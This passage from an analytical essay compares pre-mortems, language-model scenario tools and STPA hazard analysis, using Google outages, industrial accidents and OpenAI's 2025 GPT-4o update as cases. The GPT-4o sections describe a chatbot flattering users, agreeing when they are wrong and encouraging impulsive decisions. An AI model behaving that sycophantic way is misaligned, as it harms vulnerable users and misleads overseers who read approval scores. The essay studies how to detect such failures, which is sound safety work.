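The final question does most of the work. It asks for the route by which a failure escapes, and it leaves less room for blaming bad luck. A team at OpenAI might have given answers like these:

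| What happened | Why the numbers looked good | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The model agrees with users who are wrong | People reward agreement with a thumbs-up | Ask the same question with the user's stated opinion reversed, and count how often the answer changes to match |
| It encourages distressed people to act on impulse | Their conversations are a small share of the total | Have specialists compare old and new answers to prompts about health, money and relationships |
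| Some people come to depend on it | Dependence looks like loyalty in usage figures | Ask heavy users some weeks later whether it has helped them |
| Testers sensed a problem and could not describe it | A feeling has no score | Show testers unlabelled answers from both versions and record the reasons for each preference |

This example relies on hindsight. Anyone who writes the prompt today knows that the answer is sycophancy, and the table contains none of the wrong guesses that a real session would have produced. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so people might reasonably have worried that it would reveal one family member's secrets to another on a shared account, or repeat false rumours as news. If the list had been as long as the average one at Savannah River, sycophancy would have been one of 32 items, and the managers would have had to choose which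 to pursue.

In a pre-mortem, somebody would probably have listed this risk, since OpenAI already knew of it, so the follow-up would have mattered more than the list. Klein's procedure leaves follow-up to the project manager, who is often the person most committed to the plan. A launch team could instead end each entry with the measurement that should change if the failure occurs, the size of change that would count as a sign of it, and the name of the person who must then stop the release.

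That addition is essential if, as the New York Times reported, the managers had already heard the warning. They might still have felt bound by a limit they had agreed to before the A/B results arrived.

For the same reason, the session should happen early. EFCOG advises holding it before a project is committed to an irreversible course, when naming a risk sounds less like criticism of a colleague. Before an A/B test, for example, a team can list the failures that a good result would not rule out. If someone first raises them after users have said they like the new version, it sounds like an excuse for ignoring those users.

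The prompt would also work for Anthropic's 2025 faults if "users are getting worse answers" replaced the harm. An engineer might have replied that only a few requests were bad, or that the evaluations ran on healthy servers, and either reply would have led to a calculation the company could have done. The prompt is less likely to have exposed the compiler bug, because the engineers believed they had already fixed its cause, and imagining a failure doesn't give a group knowledge that none of its members have.

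Researchers could use Gallop's design to test the adapted prompt without hindsight. They could take the launch documents of obscure software failures, remove the names, and give half the teams Klein's prompt and half the adapted one. Judges who did not know which prompt a team had received would count how many teams found the documented fault and how many other items each team listed.

### Failure scenarios written by language models

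Language models can write failure scenarios in seconds, without the risk of offending colleagues. Developers have reason to want help anticipating failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses eight weeks of post-mortems from a working system of AI agents. It reports that thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks stopped 87% of the failures from recurring but prevented none of the new ones. The best detector was a person reading the system's output. These results don't show that a pre-mortem would have done better, but they do show that the lessons of old failures gave little protection against new ones.

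Several tools already use models to help designers imagine harm. *RiskLens* (2026) describes one called AHA!, which writes examples of how a planned AI system could hurt different groups of people. Another, Farsight, searches for past incidents that resemble the prompt a developer is writing, and suggests uses, affected people and harms that the developer can edit. Engineers could use it to learn about harms outside their experience. But an archive of incidents is a weak guide to failures nobody has reported, and the slow change in a chatbot's manner in April 2025 was closer to that kind of failure.

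*InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has a model run a small pre-mortem before it answers a user. The model lists possible harms, analyses their consequences and sets itself limits. In a test with 2,652 harmful prompts about finance, law and medicine, other language models rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. With no special prompt, Qwen-3-8B averaged 3.12. The average was 2.91 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 2.39 with an explicit instruction to be safe, and 2.02 when the model listed harms first.

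So thinking about specific harms helped more than thinking in general, which partly supports Klein's idea. But the judges scored only the answers, not the lists of harms. When Kim and colleagues later trained models with reinforcement learning, they again based the reward only on the final answer. A model can list the wrong harms and still give a safer answer, for instance by becoming more cautious about everything, so these scores are weak evidence about recall.

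*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) offers a closer parallel to a launch decision, using the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The company had fitted diesel cars with software that reduced pollution during official tests, so the results understated how much the cars polluted on the road. The researchers wrote a prompt from a decision-maker considering such a workaround, leaving out the year and the names. The model's first answer missed the risks and would have helped the plan proceed. After a simulation of the consequences, its answer included warnings of legal and reputational damage.

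This is one case, chosen by people who knew how it ended, and a model may still recognise a famous scandal with the names removed. The model's warnings were also mainly about damage to the company, so a launch team that wants warnings about harm to users should ask for them explicitly, as the adapted prompt does.

Forecasting questions avoid part of the hindsight problem because their answers arrive later. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a pre-mortem prompt in which a model imagines that the consensus forecast has proved badly wrong. The model has to explain the error twice, first as if the forecast was too high and then as if it was too low, and identify the false assumption each time. Launch teams could similarly ask why a good score might be misleading, and then why a bad one might be. This would make it harder to produce a list that only confirms the team's existing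 optimism or pessimism.

Language models generate scenarios easily, but somebody still has to read them and decide which to test. One response is to give the model a narrower question. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), the researchers first used STPA to identify unsafe actions in the way AI developers deploy systems internally. A language model then proposed ways each action could lead to a loss, and a second copy of the model grouped the proposals. The researchers caution that using a model this way can skew which scenarios people consider, and they present the results as candidates rather than a complete list.

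## STPA at Google: an outage that was weeks in the making

Google sets a quota on how much computing capacity each of its internal software services may use. To avoid waste, an automatic system called the quota rightsizer lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its limit. In 2021 the rightsizer received data that put the usage of a critical infrastructure service far too low, so it calculated a quota well below what the service needed.

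Google delayed each cut by several weeks so that someone could step in if the number was wrong. Nobody stepped in, because the system sent no notice that a cut was pending. When the delay ended, the cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, use this incident to explain why the company took up STPA. SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping Google's services running. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, describes what looks like the same outage, with a wait of 30 days. In his version, indicators of the coming change existed, but no engineer was monitoring them. The difference affects the repair, because Google had to build a notice if none existed, but had to make somebody responsible for reading the indicators if they were already there.

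A team running a pre-mortem on the rightsizer might have identified either fault if someone had happened to think of it. STPA relies less on luck because the analyst works through the whole system in four stages.

### Losses and hazards

The analyst starts by listing losses, the outcomes that the people responsible for the system find unacceptable. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, give lost revenue, lost trust and injury as examples, and advise leaving out causes and technical details. (This is Theo Klein, a Google engineer, not Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised pre-mortems.) For the rightsizer, a loss would be an outage of a service people rely on.

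The analyst then lists the hazards, the states of the whole system that could lead to those losses. The wording of a hazard determines when it begins. If the hazard is "a service has less quota than it needs", it begins when the cut takes effect, and the outage follows almost at once. Changing "has" to "has, or is due to get," moves the start back to when the rightsizer schedules the cut. Falzone and Treynor Sloss take this wider view and count the system as hazardous during the weeks before the cut takes effect. At any time in those weeks, an engineer who found the pending cut could have cancelled it without users noticing.

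### The control structure

Next, the analyst draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers and the processes they control. Downward arrows are control actions, and upward arrows are feedback. A controller, which may be a person or a program, uses feedback to update its model of the process and chooses its next action based on that model.

A simple diagram of the quota system has four boxes: the engineers, the rightsizer, the quota system and the service. The rightsizer sends cuts down to the quota system, which limits the service, and usage figures come back up. The engineers can cancel a pending cut, but the diagram has no arrow for notifying them of one.

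Holthaus reports that a typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes. Software engineers more often draw dataflow diagrams, which show how data moves between programs but not which data are commands, which are feedback, or which program controls which. His example dataflow diagram has 33 boxes, which is simple by Google's standards. In a real analysis, a control structure with only four boxes let his colleagues see immediately that one controller lacked the information it needed to make its decisions.

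Falzone and Treynor Sloss also use a checklist from the cybernetics pioneer W. R. Ashby. It sets four conditions for controlling a process:

| Condition | The rightsizer | The engineers during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: something to achieve | Match each quota to actual use | Keep the service running |
| Action: a way to affect the process | Lower the quota | Cancel the cut |
| Model: a picture of the process | The service uses very little | The quota is staying the same |
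| Observability: a way to learn the state of the process | Usage data, which were wrong | None, as far as the cut was concerned |

The engineers had time to act during the delay, but they had no sign that they needed to. Any safeguard that depends on someone intervening needs all four conditions, and the designers had provided for action but not for observability.

### Four ways an action can be unsafe

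In the third stage, the analyst asks when each control action would lead to a hazard. Theo Klein demonstrates with a butter knife, which is safe in butter but dangerous in an electrical outlet. An unsafe control action therefore always includes a context. There are four types, shown here for the rightsizer. Only the second example comes from Google, and the others are illustrations.

| Type | Example |
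|---|---|
| The controller does not act when it should | The rightsizer leaves a large unused quota in place while another service runs short |
| The controller takes a wrong or inadequate action | The rightsizer cuts a quota below what the service needs |
| The controller acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The rightsizer cuts a quota just before a seasonal peak |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The rightsizer keeps a temporary cut in place after demand has returned |

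Reversing each entry gives a safety requirement. Google's engineers wrote that the rightsizer must not reduce a quota below what the service "currently requires". This wording leaves a gap, because a cut that was correct when the rightsizer calculated it may be too deep several weeks later.

The analyst has to do the same for the engineers' action. "The engineers do not cancel a pending cut that is too deep" is an unsafe control action of the first type, and by asking how it could happen, the analyst finds the missing notice. An analyst who examined only the rightsizer might have found the bad data but still assumed that the engineers would catch the problem during the delay.

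### Four families of loss scenario

An unsafe control action describes what goes wrong. In the last stage, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain why. For the rightsizer, they fall into four families:

- The rightsizer itself behaves incorrectly.
- The rightsizer gets wrong feedback, or none.
- The rightsizer sends a command that never reaches the quota system.
- The quota system receives the command but behaves incorrectly.

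When Google's engineers analysed the rightsizer, a scenario from the feedback family quickly stood out. The usage figure came from a complicated calculation that used several data collectors. If the figure was too low, the rightsizer would shrink the quota, as it was designed to do.

This is the fault behind the 2021 outage, but Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not say whether the engineers wrote the scenario before or after the outage. If they wrote it before, they had correctly predicted the cause using STPA, and Google failed to fix it in time. If they wrote it afterwards, they had hindsight. Klein and colleagues report that Google first used STPA in 2020, so either order is possible.

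To generate scenarios, Klein and colleagues ask the people who know the system a series of questions. In their teaching example, an engineer fails to undo a faulty software release. They first suppose that the engineer has accurate feedback and ask why he would still do nothing. Perhaps two teams share the duty and each expects the other to respond, or he considers the alert oversensitive. They then suppose that the feedback is wrong and ask why it doesn't show the errors. There may be no alert for that type of error, the data may arrive late, the alert may go to the wrong group, or the engineer may miss it among many other alerts.

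The same questions, asked about an AI developer's monitoring suite, cover missing measurements, hidden changes and signals that nobody acts on. A bad proxy is also a feedback problem, because its signal arrives on time but is misleading.

### Why the service-level targets did not reveal the hazard

Google normally protects reliability with service-level objectives, which are targets for how well a component must perform. A target of 99.9% availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Engineers call this allowance the error budget, and alarms warn them when a service is using it up too quickly.

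During the wait, the threatened service still had its full quota, so the pending cut used none of its error budget. The rightsizer would have met its own target too, since it reliably computed the quotas its design prescribed from the data it received. Even the data collectors could have met targets for speed and uptime, since those targets do not measure whether the data is correct.

Klein, Barroso and Holtaus (2026), in *STPA for Software Workshop*, argue that most of the outages nobody is looking for arise from interactions between parts that all work to specification. They give no figures, but the quota incident fits this description. Stricter targets for the same components would not have helped. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that the remedies were to redesign parts of the system that had seemed unrelated to the rightsizer.

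Error budgets also make sense only when some failure is tolerable. Google's budget for a privacy breach or permanent data loss is zero, so an alarm that goes off at the first failures comes too late.

### The neglected half of the loop

Before the analysis, engineers had put a lot of work into the rightsizer's algorithm but paid less attention to the usage figures it relied on. Google has often found the same imbalance as it has analysed more systems, according to the USENIX article. Holthaus observes that most developers design the control path thoughtfully but spend little or no time on the feedback path. When he and his colleagues introduce STPA to a new team, they frequently find missing or inadequate feedback.

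In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Snover, a senior engineer at the company, also names broken feedback as a frequent finding. He says the second biggest problem is unclear goals. When he asks what a system is supposed to do, he often gets no answer.

These impressions come from people who run the analyses, and STPA directs their attention to feedback. A reviewer reading code line by line might find different common faults. But the individual findings can be convincing, as a case from Google Maps shows.

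The Maps team was designing a program to read lists of closed roads from an outside supplier and update the map. The program would compare each new list with the previous one and send only the differences. Suppose 25th Street first appears on Tuesday's list, but the update to the map fails. On Wednesday the street is on both lists, so the program finds no difference and never tries again. Drivers keep getting directions down a closed street, although every component is doing what its designers intended.

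The program used its previous list as if that list were the map. It received no feedback from the map itself. The revised design added that feedback.

Theo Klein recounts that everyone who had looked at the original design approved it. He then asked the developers for an hour and a half, and they found three gaps in that time. They asked for more sessions and ended up finding seven design flaws. The exercise took five engineers about 27 hours, including the fixes. The fixes took little work because nobody had built the system yet.

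This is better evidence than the quota incident because the analysis came before any failure, and a reader can follow the logic of the road-closure flaw and see that it is real. The ordinary review had also missed the flaw. But the case doesn't show whether the same engineers would have found it by spending another 27 hours on an ordinary review.

### Turning an assumption into a monitor

Engineers can fix some of the faults they find by changing the design, but faults that depend on conditions that may change after launch need a monitor. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes how to derive one from a hazard analysis. Engineers write down each assumption that the system's safety depends on, then check regularly whether it still holds. A leading indicator is a warning sign that such an assumption has failed or is becoming dangerously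 weak.

Leveson uses the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, to show what can happen when nobody checks an assumption. Airliners carry a device that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers assumed that pilots would follow the device if it contradicted the air traffic controller, and that airlines would train them to do so. The airline involved had not trained its pilots this way for a long time, and apparently nobody was checking. A periodic review of training records could have revealed the problem before the collision.

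Collecting more metrics is a poor substitute for knowing which assumptions matter. NASA's shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month before the loss of Columbia in 2003, and none of them helped predict the accident. People may also adjust an alarm to suit a system that has become less safe. Before the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, one of the worst industrial accidents in history, Union Carbide had turned off the refrigeration for a dangerous chemical at its plant there and raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match.

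For each leading indicator, Leveson asks for the assumption behind it, how and when to check it, and what to do if it proves false. Applied to the quota incident, the result might look like this:

| Assumption | How to check it | When | Action if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usage figure is correct | Compare it with a separate measurement taken on the machines | Before scheduling a cut | Block the cut |
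| Someone responsible for the service knows about the cut | Require a confirmation | Within three days of scheduling | Cancel the cut |
| The service will still have enough capacity | Measure its use on the machines again | On the last day of the wait | Cancel the cut |

The measurements have to be separate because a monitor that uses the controller's data will repeat its mistake. Suppose a service uses 1,000 processors, but the faulty data put the figure at 200, and the rightsizer schedules a quota of 250. A monitor using the same data would compare 250 with 200 and report spare capacity, while a monitor with its own source would compare 250 with 1,000 and show the shortfall.

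Leveson chooses which assumptions to watch by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating a probability. She has investigated many accidents caused by hazards that engineers had dismissed as too unlikely. Her rule could produce many monitors, although engineers can deal with some assumptions by changing the design. An early version of her approach identified 250 potential risks in a new NASA management structure, but most did not need continual assessment.

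She also advises agreeing on the action before anyone finds that the assumption is false, when people have less reason to deny it. Somebody outside the project may have to take the responsibility, because they are under less pressure to keep the project on schedule.

The evidence that these indicators work is thin. Leveson describes a trial at a drinking-water plant, where researchers used an extension of STPA to derive 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant. Managers and staff thought 14 were important enough to add to their safety system. Leveson does not report whether any of the 14 later gave warning of a real problem, and she calls her own experience of the method's feasibility anecdotal.

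The *STPA Handbook*, the standard manual, which Leveson wrote with John Thomas in 2018, has a chapter on leading indicators. Identifying these indicators is an extra step after the analysis, so a team that stops at a list of scenarios will have no new monitors.

### How strong Google's evidence is

In 2021, Tim Falzone and Thomas described a pilot of STPA at Google. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months and found defects. It also reports Google's claim that the analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if Google had done it at the start. Elsewhere, the paper quotes the phrase as "4 other major incidents", which suggests that the engineers began with an incident they already knew about.

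Preventing four major outages would easily justify five months of part-time work. But the claim that the analysis would have prevented them depends on three judgements: that it would have included the relevant defects even without knowledge of the incidents, that managers would have prioritized those defects among all the other findings, and that engineers would have fixed them in time.

The number also lacks a denominator, the total number of major incidents that the systems in the pilot had in the period studied. Preventing four out of five would be a remarkable result, but if there were 40, the analysis would have missed nine out of ten.

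Neither man was a neutral judge. Thomas helped develop STPA, according to his biography in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas, 2026), and Falzone runs STPA sessions at Google. This is a reason to have someone else check their findings, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

Google reports hundreds of scenarios but no control group and no count of false alarms. We don't know what equally able engineers would have found in the same number of weeks with a checklist or by reading old incident reports.

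Google also rarely completes an STPA. Theo Klein estimates that the company usually does about 20% of one, mostly because the engineers have found so much by then. The Maps team covered about a fifth of its control structure. Klein's team then ranks the scenarios mainly by how cheaply it can prevent them. Snover argues that such shortcuts are necessary in commercial software because nobody there can afford the thoroughness of a nuclear plant.

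That is a sensible way to use engineers' time, but it weakens any claim about completeness. Klein and colleagues describe the output of STPA as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss", and a fifth of an analysis can't provide that. We also can't infer from seven flaws in a fifth of the Maps design that the whole design has 35, because engineers tend to begin where they expect trouble.

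Results also depend on who does the analysis. Holthaus found it very hard to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop. About half of those who registered for a later three-day course attended, and most participants did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google's published successes therefore come mainly from teams with expert help, and some of the credit may belong to the experts. A small analysis need not take much work, though. In MIT PSAS's *STPA for program management* (2025), two facilitators and the programme's owner spent about 50 hours over four months analysing a scheme for curating training in generative AI.

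For every system it has analysed with STPA, Google could list the outages since then and ask engineers who had not seen the analysis to write down the cause of each. Others could then check which causes were already among the analysis's scenarios. This count would leave out faults that were fixed before they caused an outage, but any cause missing from the scenarios would be a documented miss, and Google's accounts include none. In its own overview of the subject, Google still described itself as "exploring" the theory of accidents on which STPA rests.

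### The GPT-4o update as a control problem

When OpenAI released its update to GPT-4o in April 2025, the company's managers were the controller and the release was the control action. Their feedback included evaluation scores and testers' comments, but they gave the most weight to user approval. The loss to avoid was harm to users, and the hazard was a model in general use that encouraged people to make harmful decisions.

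An analyst could have written unsafe control actions of all four types:

- OpenAI does not withdraw an update that is harming users.
- OpenAI releases an update that pleases users at their expense.
- OpenAI releases an update before anyone has investigated the testers' concerns.
- OpenAI stops an A/B test before longer-term effects can appear.

For the release, the feedback family leads an analyst to ask how approval could be high while the model was harming people. The analyst can ask this without having thought of sycophancy, but answering it takes someone who knows how people respond to flattery. This is why Theo Klein calls STPA a "question-prompting engine".

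The control structure would also have shown that thumbs-up ratings went both into the training and up to the managers, so the A/B test was not an independent check, though it may have seemed like one. Leveson describes a similar mistake on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where the blowout preventer's redundant parts could all fail from the same cause.

The launch relied on the assumption that answers users like are good for them. OpenAI could have checked this by asking specialists to judge highly rated answers about health, money and relationships from both versions, without telling them which version produced each answer. If the specialists rated the new version's answers lower, a gain in user approval would no longer count in favour of the launch. The company would agree on this rule before seeing the A/B results, and someone outside the launch team would apply it.

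Like the pre-mortem example, this one relies on hindsight. In April 2025, the assumption about approval would have been one of many on the analyst's list.

The New York Times reported that the managers had already heard a clear warning. If so, this is a different type of scenario, in which the controller receives accurate feedback and the fault is in how it makes decisions. An analyst would then have asked who could stop the release and what evidence would make them do it.

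## Hazard analyses checked against real accidents

Google's accounts of STPA do not show how much the method misses. Engineers in the chemical and nuclear industries have used hazard analysis for much longer, and a few have checked it against accidents whose causes they already knew. Some judged whether an analysis would have identified the cause. Others gave analysts the design of a system that had been in an accident, without mentioning the accident. Most of these tests involve three methods from the 1950s and 1960s, either alone or compared with STPA.

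### Three older methods

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists a system's components, asks how each could fail and traces the effects up to the whole system. Fault tree analysis starts with one unwanted event and works down to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design using guide words such as "no" and "more" to identify possible deviations, then asks what could cause each one and what would follow. For "no flow" in a pipe, for example, the team would look for blockages and closed valves.

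*Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) illustrates fault trees with a tank supplied by two pumps. ("I&C" stands for instrumentation and control.) Each pump has four possible faults, and the tank runs short only if both pumps fail, so 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of faults can cause a shortage. If each pump independently failed 1% of the time, both would be down one time in 10,000.

An analyst who builds the tree from component failures will leave out the case where a control program switches off both pumps because its designers forgot about one operating mode. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a real loss of this kind, the Mars Polar Lander, in which every part worked as designed. As the lander's legs unfolded, they sent false signals to the software. Engineers knew this would happen but had not written it into the software's requirements, so the software treated the signals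 as a sign of landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

FMEA is also limited because it considers only one cause of an effect at a time, as Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. OpenAI's checks on its GPT-4o update had the same weakness because the company tested the changes one by one.

But FMEA's scoring does suit a search for blind spots. The analyst scores each failure mode for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to set priorities. On five-point scales, a failure with severity 5 and likelihood 2 gets a priority of 10 if existing checks are almost certain to catch it, and 50 if they are almost certain to miss it. Sulaman and colleagues define the detection scale the other way round, so in their version the blind spot would get the 10. A review of a monitoring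 suite that uses FMEA should give the highest detection scores to the failures that are hardest to detect.

### An estimate from 69 incidents

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They treated each description as a record of what had contributed to the event, then decided which of those contributors an analysis of the whole plant would have identified.

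They assessed HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis and the management oversight and risk tree. Action error analysis covers the mistakes operators could make during a task, and the tree is a chart of possible failings in how an organisation controls its risks.

| Where the contributor lay | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 0.66 |
| Human actions | 0.49 |
| Management and information | 0.33 |
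| All contributors | 0.55 |

These shares are estimates of recall, which few other studies of hazard analysis offer. But the evaluators only read what had gone wrong and judged whether a team using each method would have thought of it; nobody carried out the analyses. A cause tends to look easy to find once it has been explained, so the true shares may well be lower. They could also be higher if experienced teams notice things that the written procedure does not lead them to.

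The figures also count contributors, and most accidents have several. Suppose an accident needed three contributors, and an analysis had a 55% chance of identifying each, independently of the others. It would identify at least one of them 91% of the time, which might be enough to prevent the accident. It would identify all three only 17% of the time, which is poor for an engineer who wants to understand the accident.

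Suokas and Pyy found that the hardest contributors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and wrong diagnoses of the process's state. Anthropic's faults in 2025 included something like each of these. Its engineers removed a workaround too soon, its procedure for choosing tokens was flawed, and the company at first misread users' complaints.

The low share for management and information may still be too high. Suokas and Pyy expected analyses to cover these causes mainly in general terms. An entry such as "staff may lack training" matches many accidents, but a manager can't use it to decide which staff to train, or in what. The result can change considerably depending on whether an evaluator counts such an entry as a hit.

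Another difficulty is that different people get different results from the same method. Three years earlier, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas tested HAZOP and work safety analysis, which looks for ways people could be injured doing a job. He had analysts examine the same object independently and compared their results. He also checked each method against other methods and actual accidents. The analyses produced a lot of useful information but had obvious gaps.

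Suokas traced many of the omissions to the way analysts search. Both methods work more like rules of thumb than like an algorithm that takes the analyst through every case. When two competent people use the same method on the same plant and one lists a real cause that the other lacks, the method alone cannot have been enough to find it. (The overlap between two such lists can also help to estimate what both people missed.)

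STPA makes part of the search more systematic because the analyst asks the same four questions about every control action. Explaining why an unsafe action might happen still depends on the analyst's imagination and knowledge of the system.

### The blind study of a coolant injection system

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, compared several hazard analysis methods by having analysts apply them to a high pressure coolant injection system, which pumps water into a nuclear reactor that is losing coolant. A real accident had happened at a plant of this design, but the analysts did not know about it. Thomas, in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, calls it a blind study and gives the question as "which can identify the accident?"

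According to Teikari, the methods included FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP, STPA, event trees (which follow the possible consequences of an initial fault) and a few others. Only STPA produced a scenario for the accident.

The blind design makes this much better evidence than a demonstration in hindsight. How much better depends on who the analysts were, how long each team worked, and who decided whether a scenario matched the accident, none of which Teikari reports. If a fault tree included the right valve but the wrong reason for its position, one judge might call that a miss and another a partial success.

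Teikari took the result from *An STPA Primer* (2013), by Leveson and colleagues, so his account is not independent confirmation. It is also unclear whether STPA's developers took part in the study itself. In *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (2021), Thomas, Birla and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study as independent of the method's developers. But Thomas, who helped develop STPA, lists the coolant injection study in his slides among applications of the more formal version of the method he presents there. He does not say in the slides who did the analysis. If a developer did it, STPA may have done better partly because its user was more expert.

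### Accidents that other methods had already missed

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP exist. She says published ones often compare HAZOP experts with STPA novices on very simple systems. The comparison she considers the most scientific examined a system that removes carbon dioxide at a fertilizer plant.

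Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP that produced 436 actions, and independent reviewers checked it for gaps. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team had not identified the need to cut off the seal gas supply when a unit called the methanator shut down. Experienced STPA practitioners then analysed the system without knowing about the fire, using only information available before the plant opened. They identified the cause of the fire and the necessary corrections. Their team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time.

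The cause was a function missing from the design. HAZOP works well for examining what happens when a flow stops or a pressure rises, but a missing function doesn't produce a deviation until it is needed. In STPA, analysts ask what happens if a controller fails to act, which leads them more directly to the missing function.

However, the comparison could not have favoured HAZOP, because the fire became the test case after the HAZOP had failed to anticipate it. The test also could not include accidents that the HAZOP had prevented.

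Suppose a plant has 100 design flaws. A HAZOP finds 90, which the engineers fix, and the other ten later cause incidents. If an STPA team finds eight of those ten, STPA will seem far better than HAZOP. But if STPA would have found only 70 of the 90 fixed flaws, it would have found 78 in total, 12 fewer than the HAZOP. The fertilizer study is therefore good evidence that STPA can add to a careful HAZOP, but weak evidence that it could replace one.

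The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also tried the method in blind exercises. Thomas and colleagues describe seminars and workshops in which 59 NRC staff took part. Participants analysed a real control system individually, and later worked on two real systems in randomly assigned groups of two to eight. The systems had flaws that professional teams using standard techniques had overlooked and that had led to real events. Participants learned about the flaws only after submitting their results.

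All the groups found real flaws, with far less training than the 80-hour course for practitioners. Groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results. These findings suggest that people who did not invent STPA can use it successfully, though the groups had an expert to answer questions about the process.

No group used a different method, so the exercise does not separate the effect of STPA from that of a fresh look. People in a training workshop may also suspect that the instructor chose a flawed example. An engineer reviewing a new design has no such hint and may stop looking sooner.

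The staff themselves had reservations, because they did not know how strongly the quality of an analysis depends on the analysts' competence, and the NRC had no specific criteria for judging the results. A regulator needs that knowledge and those criteria before it can accept an analysis as evidence that a plant is safe.

STPA passed all five tests on real flaws, which covered the coolant injection system, the fertilizer plant and the three systems at the NRC. A method with a recall of 55%, the share that Suokas and Pyy estimated for older methods, would pass five independent tests about one time in twenty, and a method with a recall of 80% would pass them about one time in three. The results therefore suggest that STPA finds more than half of such flaws, but it could easily miss one in five. This assumes that the tests are a fair sample and that failed tests would also have been published.

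### Comparisons by other researchers

Leveson and Thomas make a much broader claim in their handbook. They refer to many evaluations of STPA against traditional methods and write that "in all of these evaluations" STPA found every scenario the other methods found, and many more. They add that STPA took much less time and money. They cite presentations at MIT's own workshops on STPA as support.

In 2014, Teikari found only a limited number of applications that did not directly involve Leveson or her students. Comparisons by other researchers support part of the handbook's claim but are less favourable on cost and on the value of the additional findings.

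*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) supports the claim that STPA finds more. At the University of Stuttgart, 21 students in three groups applied FMEA, fault trees and STPA to the software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. With STPA they identified significantly more distinct software safety requirements, such as a rule that a door must stay shut while the train is moving. They found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

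STPA also took these inexperienced analysts longer, contrary to the handbook's claim about cost. The researchers measured success by counting different requirements, which favours STPA because it turns every unsafe control action into a requirement. A student could score well by writing many requirements that the software already met. The researchers were not complete outsiders, since they published another paper on STPA with Leveson the same year.

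Sulaman and colleagues used FMEA on a car system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond, then compared the findings with an earlier STPA of the same system. The two methods gave similar results, and neither was clearly better. This is surprising because STPA should have had an advantage on a system with so much software and so many interactions.

One explanation is that the FMEA was unusually broad. It included a version adapted for software, and its list of possible causes covered faulty communication between components as well as broken parts. The STPA was also done first, so the people doing the FMEA may have found more because they remembered its results. Sulaman and colleagues compared the findings qualitatively and did not check either list against an accident hidden from the analysts.

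Adapting FMEA to software does not reliably solve FMEA's problems, though. NRC staff examined six versions of software FMEA and found no sound technical basis for requiring nuclear operators to use any of them.

Teikari reports that Song applied STPA to one of the shutdown systems at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada. Engineers had already analysed the system with FMEA. STPA identified more hazards, failure modes and causes, but none of the additions was particularly significant.

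Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysed a backup system at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant. The system adds water to the spent fuel pool if normal cooling fails and the water starts to boil away. The plant's existing risk model listed four operator errors and 40 ways in which 27 components could fail. STPA identified all of them.

It also described the human errors more fully. The existing model assigns a single probability to operators failing to recognise that they need the system or failing to operate it. Koivisto's scenarios include causes, such as flooding or radiation that keeps a worker from reaching the valves, or wrong instructions that lead him to connect the pump to an empty tank. In another scenario the worker does everything correctly, but air in the pipe destroys the pump because nobody can reach the valve that would release the air.

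Even so, Koivisto concluded that STPA seemed to offer "little benefit compared to the added analysis time." The system has no automatic control, and workers operate most of its valves by hand, so STPA had few chances to reveal faulty software. The 40 failure modes came from an earlier analysis, so finding all of them shows that STPA covered what the plant's engineers already knew, but not how much both analyses missed.

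### More causes, or the ones that matter

These results fit a narrower claim than the handbook's. STPA seems to find missing functions, misleading feedback and harmful interactions that older methods can overlook, especially where software and people share control. This is an advantage when reviewing an AI system, which may cause harm even when every component is working. For a simple system whose parts mainly break or jam, an FMEA may find nearly as much with less work.

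The number of causes on a list is a poor measure of their importance. In his dissertation, Suokas therefore also measured omissions by the number of accidents and days of absence from work they accounted for. Suppose a workshop has six hazards, five of which cause the loss of one working day each, while the sixth causes the loss of 60. An analysis that finds only the five small hazards has a recall of 83% but covers 8% of the lost days, while one that finds only the large hazard has a recall of 17% but covers 92% of them.

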